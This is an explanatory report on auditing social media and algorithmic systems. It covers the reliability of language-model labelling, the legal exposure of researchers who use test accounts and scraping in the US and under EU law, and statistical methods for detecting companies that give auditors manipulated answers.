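Language models can do more than run the accounts. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), a position paper without measured results, proposed building a general model of users, content and their interactions that works across platforms. The model would help experts design test scenarios and predict what a simulated user would do next, so auditors wouldn't have to write new rules for every site. KInIT has since built parts of the system for TikTok and YouTube Shorts, but a researcher still has to turn each scenario into actual accounts.

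There is more evidence on the automated labelling, which was needed because 200,000 posts are too many to read by hand. Morosini and colleagues used one language model to label posts as political or polarising and an older program to detect toxicity. They checked the language model against 200 hand-labelled posts but don't report how often its labels matched.

Labelling errors that are equally common in both feeds usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 20% of For You posts and 15% of Following posts lean right, an amplification of 33%. If the model correctly labels 80% of the right-leaning posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the measured shares will be 24% and 20.5%, an amplification of only 17%. Errors that are more common in one feed can create a gap where none exists. The left-leaning figures call for particular caution, because the model labelled just 6.5% of posts in the agents'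 Following feeds as left-leaning, whereas Gauthier and colleagues classed 32% of posts in real users' chronological feeds as liberal. Some of that difference comes from studying different users, and some probably comes from different labelling rules.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. For results near the 5% significance threshold, the error rate approached 70%. Political ideology was among the hardest things to label. Newer models should do better, but the high error rate near the threshold is a further reason to distrust the 26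 persona-level findings. The main amplification results are much further from the threshold.

Pecher and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, did publish their error rates. They ran 68 accounts, none of which TikTok banned, and used GPT-4.1 to decide whether each video matched the account's topic and opinion. On a test set, it identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time and the opinion 90% to 100%. The researchers had found the test videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", so these were probably easier to classify than the videos in a feed.

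Even an accurate model can badly miscount a rare topic. If 100 out of 10,000 videos are about vaccines, and the model finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will count 199, about half of them wrongly. Eight of the accounts started with only an interest in vaccines but also watched any cooking videos that TikTok recommended. In 15 days, GPT-4.1 labelled just 126 of their videos as being about vaccines, so wrong labels could make up much of that total. The count of 5,117 political videos received by the US politics accounts is much more reliable.

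In January 2026, four more accounts watched both left- and right-leaning political videos on TikTok, which mostly recommended left-leaning ones, the opposite of the pattern on X. The reported p-value is very small, but all the videos came from only four accounts' feeds, so the result provides little evidence about how much such feeds vary between accounts.

KInIT's procedure for checking a model's labels is a sensible minimum. Staff check a random sample by hand and change the model or the prompt if accuracy falls below a set threshold, such as 90%. In the audit by Solarova and colleagues, two people checked the advertising topics. One agreed with the model 95% of the time and the other 85%, mainly because they drew the line between fashion and beauty differently.

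### What X users could test themselves

Any X user can compare the two feeds without a fake account or an agent. A group could save the first 100 posts from each, as the participants in the 2023 study did, and have a language model label them. The group would need at least 18 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in right-leaning posts from 14.9% to 18.4%. It would need more in practice, because the posts in one person's feed resemble each other and the size of the rise varies between people. Volunteers who already suspect X of bias are less of a problem here than in the Apple Card complaints, because each person's chronological feed serves as the comparison. The group should also label a hundred or more posts from each feed by hand, without knowing which feed they came from, to check whether the model makes more mistakes on one feed than the other.

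A small group would find it much harder to test whether X's feed responds to a user's age or sex. With 826 accounts, Morosini and colleagues could estimate the effect of an older birth date on right-leaning content to within about 1.2 points either way. With 40 accounts, the margin would be more than 5 points, which is larger than the total increase the algorithm produced.

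## The right to test and the reliability of official data

Most large platforms restrict fake accounts and scraping, so many outside audits break their terms of service. In the United States, breaking those terms is now unlikely to be a crime on its own, but the platform can still sue the testers or close their accounts. In the EU, the largest platforms must give some researchers data on request. Requesting data is legally safer than breaking the terms, but the evidence then comes from the company being tested.

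### When a fake account is a crime

American researchers used to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s. The law makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms decide what is authorised, anyone who breaks them by signing up under an invented name could be committing a federal crime.

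Four academics and a news publisher challenged the law in 2016 without waiting to be prosecuted. One was Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the main audit designs. By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), only the claims of Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove remained. They planned to post fictitious profiles and job listings on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether race, sex or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. Each profile or listing would state that it wasn't real. The Justice Department didn't expect to prosecute research like this, but one of its senior officials testified that a prosecution wasn't "impossible".

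Judge John Bates ruled that the plans were not criminal. He held that a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password meant for somebody else. Wilson and Mislove would log in to accounts they had created themselves, and would pay where a site charged for access. Bates didn't want a site's terms to define the crime, because terms are long and subject to change, and because website owners would in effect be writing criminal law.

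In his ruling, Bates did not decide whether the First Amendment protects this kind of research. He left open what happens if a tester gains access using a real company's business details, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder, or continues after the site sends a letter demanding that they stop. A district court's ruling also doesn't bind other judges.

The Supreme Court's decision a year later does bind them. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate for money in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the Court ruled for him by six votes to three, because misusing information that a person is entitled to see doesn't violate the Act. A person exceeds authorised access only by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them.

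This ruling makes it much harder to prosecute a tester for breaking a site's rules on how people may use information. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. The essay *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues that a letter telling someone to stay out should have the same legal force as a password, and admits that most commentators disagree. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy, which it can change, telling prosecutors that breaking a site's terms is not enough for a federal charge. The policy gives fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example.

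So the AI agents that browsed X under invented names probably exposed their creators to a contract claim more than to prosecution.

### Lawsuits and account bans

Breaking a contract can be expensive even though it isn't a crime. The company hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably didn't violate the anti-hacking law, even though LinkedIn had told hiQ in a letter to stop. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who used fake profiles. The company accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

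A platform that sues for breach of contract normally has to show how much money it lost. A dozen test accounts cost LinkedIn almost nothing, so most testers have more to fear from legal fees than from damages. The platform can also close a tester's account, which is cheaper than suing and doesn't require a judge's approval.

### Facebook and two browser extensions

The Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU) asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, Facebook wrote to the researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, demanding that they stop using the tool and take down their earlier results. Edelson and McCoy continued the project.

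In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its official data tools, saying they were scraping in breach of its terms (Wagner and Nix's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*, 2021). Facebook also implied that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had required it to act. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), the FTC official Samuel Levine told Mark Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, and Facebook conceded the point. The settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research, according to Levine's letter as quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021). Facebook doesn't appear to have sued the researchers or restored their accounts.

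The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had a similar extension for Instagram, which about 1,500 volunteers installed from March 2020. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke Facebook's terms, and also broke data protection law by collecting information about people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it collected only what Instagram showed its volunteers. But Facebook had mentioned "more formal engagement" if they couldn't settle the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue, though Facebook denied making one. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July and deleted the data.

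No judge considered either dispute. Facebook stopped one project with a meeting and disrupted the other with an account ban, so it never had to prove that the research broke any rule.

### X sues over critical reports

X, formerly Twitter, did sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that publishes reports on harmful content, in July 2023. That February, CCDH had estimated that ten accounts reinstated under Elon Musk would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had collected their posts with a scraping tool, and Twitter's terms prohibited scraping. CCDH had also allegedly searched Twitter data through another non-profit's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media posts under licence. X claimed that CCDH's reports had driven away advertisers and cost it at least tens of millions of dollars.

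In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole lawsuit, including a claim under the anti-hacking law. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X sought compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports, but the scraping itself hadn't caused that loss. X hadn't sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove the reports false. Breyer also applied a California law that lets judges throw out weak lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues.

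X appealed, arguing that it brought ordinary contract claims for economic loss and that Breyer wrongly treated them as a defamation claim (MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024)). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges sounded sceptical of X's claims, and one questioned its theory of contract damages (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). A win for X would revive the case without deciding its claims.

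The ruling doesn't give researchers a general right to scrape. A platform that sought only the cost of extra server capacity would avoid the problem that defeated X's claim. In November 2024, X added a clause to its terms that sets damages at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day. If courts enforce this clause, X won't need to prove how much the scraping cost it. Small audits fall well below the limit. For example, the agents on X made about 243,000 decisions about posts in 24 days.

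X has also sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. Another judge, William Alsup, dismissed that case in 2024 but left X free to amend its complaint. He doubted that X was trying to protect users' privacy, because it was willing to let others copy their posts "so long as it gets paid", Courthouse News reported.

### Asking for the data under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers public data, and Article 40(4) covers data inside the company.

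| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments, numbers of likes | Records of what the platform recommended, results of its own tests |
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers at universities and other research organisations, after vetting |
| Who handles the request | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland |
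| Available since | August 2023 for the first platforms | October 2025 |

Both groups must disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure, and they may request only the data they need. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to children, elections and fundamental rights. Researchers who want internal data must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

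People don't qualify for access just because a system has affected them. A woman who suspects that Facebook isn't showing her mechanics' jobs can't use either article to demand its delivery records, though she can request her own data under the GDPR, as Uber's drivers did. A university could apply for the delivery records, because discrimination counts as a systemic risk. The Act doesn't help people seeking data from Uber or Workday, because neither company is on the Commission's list.

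Public data is also of limited use for many audit questions. It can show that a post exists and how many people liked it, but a personalised feed isn't public. To find out what TikTok shows a 16-year-old, researchers still need internal records, volunteers or test accounts.

### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, its first fine under the Act. Two concerned X's paid checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The third concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, including by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the access problem.

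X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026, and the case appears to still be pending. An appeal doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so X must comply unless the court orders otherwise. In the meantime, the finding gives qualified researchers a good argument that a platform's terms can't stop them from scraping public posts for research on systemic risks. The finding doesn't cover fake accounts or people who scrape for other reasons.

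In October 2025, the European Commission said in preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that their burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. So even a successful request may not produce data good enough for an audit.

### Why official answers may differ from what users get

A company that knows who is testing its system can show that person different results. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and to show them cars in the app that didn't exist. A company could similarly give auditors misleading data, or a test interface that behaves differently from the system everyone else uses. Researchers call this fairwashing. It is easier to do when auditors use an official channel than when they use test accounts, because the company already knows who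 they are.

There are documented discrepancies, though these don't prove deceit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, mention a Meta data-sharing programme that suffered a major setback when problems turned up in the data it had given scientists. They also cite a study of Facebook's recommendations that was criticised because the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, add that TikTok's official data differed from what its public site displayed around the 2024 European elections. Bugs, deleted posts and delays can cause such differences, but whatever the cause, they are a problem for an auditor who relies on the data.

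Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so women's approval rate is 0.5 times men's. The regulator uses the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which the ratio should be at least 0.8. If the lender tells the auditor that it approved 48 of the women, the ratio becomes 0.8 and the lender passes. An honest lender could have given the same answers, so the auditor can't detect the lie from the answers alone. Asking about another thousand people won't help if the lender alters those answers in the same way.

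### Comparing two sources

The method in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* compares the official answers with a second set of observations that the company doesn't control, such as the decisions real customers received. The auditor also needs a rule for matching the two sets, because they may describe people differently. For example, an official interface might have a field for sex, while an application form has only a first name from which to guess it.

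Matching will sometimes go wrong even if the company is honest, so the auditor has to know how often to expect mismatches. Let p be the share of cases that the rule matches correctly, and γ the share of official answers that the company has changed. Then

expected mismatch rate = γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The first term covers changed answers that the comparison exposes, and the second covers unchanged answers that look wrong because of a matching error. The auditor counts the mismatches and flags the company if the count exceeds a limit that an honest company would stay within at least 95% of the time.

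In the lender's case, suppose 50 of the women show the auditor the decisions they actually received, and the matching rule is right 95% of the time. An honest lender would produce 2.5 mismatches on average and six or more only about 4% of the time, so the auditor flags a lender with six or more. This lender changed the answers for 18% of the women, so the expected mismatch rate is 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.05, or 21.2%, about 11 mismatches in 50. The test would catch the lender about 97% of the time.

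If the matching rule were right only 80% of the time, the auditor would have to allow up to 15 mismatches, and the chance of catching the lender would fall to about 48%. The auditor also needs more checks when the lender has changed fewer answers. If the lender had changed 5% of them and the rule were 95% accurate, the auditor would need about 200 checks for an 80% chance of noticing.

If the company changes 1% of its answers, the mismatch rate rises from 5% to 5.9%. An auditor who knows the matching rule's error rate only to within a percentage point can't tell whether the company or the rule caused the increase, however many cases they check. The auditor also can't rely on the company for the error rate. If the lender convinced the auditor that 21% of honest cases would fail to match, the test would catch the lender no more than 5% of the time.

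The method also fails if the company recognises the people collecting the second set of data and gives them special treatment too. Test accounts are vulnerable to this, but past decisions about ordinary customers are much safer because the company made them before it knew anyone would compare them.

### What the two-source experiments found

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues tested the method on simulated companies, using a standard collection of US census records. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000, and it gave women a positive result at 24% of the rate for men. They then created an official version that changed some of the women's negative results to positive. Once it had changed 32% of them, an auditor with only the official version would conclude that the system was fair.

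The auditor in the experiment had 750 queries to divide between measuring fairness and checking for manipulation. The second source lacked a field for sex, so sex was inferred from the last letter of the French first names that the researchers had added to the records. This simple rule was right 94.2% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that the test caught the manipulation 70% of the time when 127 of the queries were used for checks.

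That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula, which gives a detection rate of almost 100% for the same numbers. The formula for the smallest manipulation that would fool a single-source auditor also has a problem, because as printed it produces a negative number. The paper's guarantee about how many checks are enough depends on that second formula, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the guarantee as it stands. The mismatch test is ordinary statistics and doesn't depend on the formula.

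Checks also use up queries that the auditor needs to measure fairness. With about 340 checks, the reported detection rate reached 100%, but the margin of error on the fairness ratio was 0.57, which is too large to show whether a company has reached 0.8.

### Checking against known answers

An auditor who can't find out what answers users received may still know the correct ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* studies an auditor with a private collection of cases whose correct answers are known. The auditor submits the cases, measures whether the answers are fair, and counts how many are wrong. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong, and too many errors will reveal the manipulation.

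The auditor's dataset has to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Regulators who test companies on public datasets are therefore easy to fool.

Secrecy isn't always enough to expose altered answers, because systems nobody has tampered with make mistakes too. Suppose a company's system approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, with 500 people in each. The company can close the gap by changing 50 answers, which adds at most 5 percentage points to the system's error rate. If the system is normally wrong 10% of the time and the auditor tolerates an error rate of up to 11%, the auditor will probably notice. If the task is harder and the auditor has to tolerate 20%, the changed answers will pass as ordinary mistakes.

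The experiments showed the same pattern. The researchers simulated audits of models that had to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities, or predict from Minnesota census records who had a job. They measured the gap in positive results between women and men for the photographs, and between white people and everyone else for the census records. To manipulate the audits, they applied four published methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers that the auditor would see.

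With an audit of 100 queries, the simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly all the unfairness of the original models. As the audit grew to 5,000 queries, the amount a company could hide fell towards zero for smile recognition, because good models rarely give different answers on that task. Some unfairness still stayed hidden in the other three settings (high cheekbones in the photographs, and two kinds of model for the job predictions).

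In theory, detection also fails completely if the known answers are perfectly equal between the groups, because a company that manipulates its answers to make them fairer also moves them closer to what the auditor expects, and so appears more accurate. The theory also assumes that an honest company's system always stays within the auditor's error limit. In practice, an honest company with a mediocre system could exceed that limit and appear to be cheating.

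A larger obstacle for most outside audits is that nobody knows the right answers. People can agree on whether a face is smiling, but there is no agreed standard for which applicants deserve an interview or who should see an advertisement for a mechanic's job. The two-source method is more promising for those systems because auditors only have to check whether the company gave them the same answers it gave users.

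Checking official data against what users see requires someone to collect records from users. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues want audit rules to guarantee access to the interfaces that the public uses as well as to official test interfaces. The Commission's objection to X's scraping ban partly meets this demand for public posts. For personalised feeds, prices and job advertisements, auditors would still depend on users who share their records or on test accounts that the platform can close.
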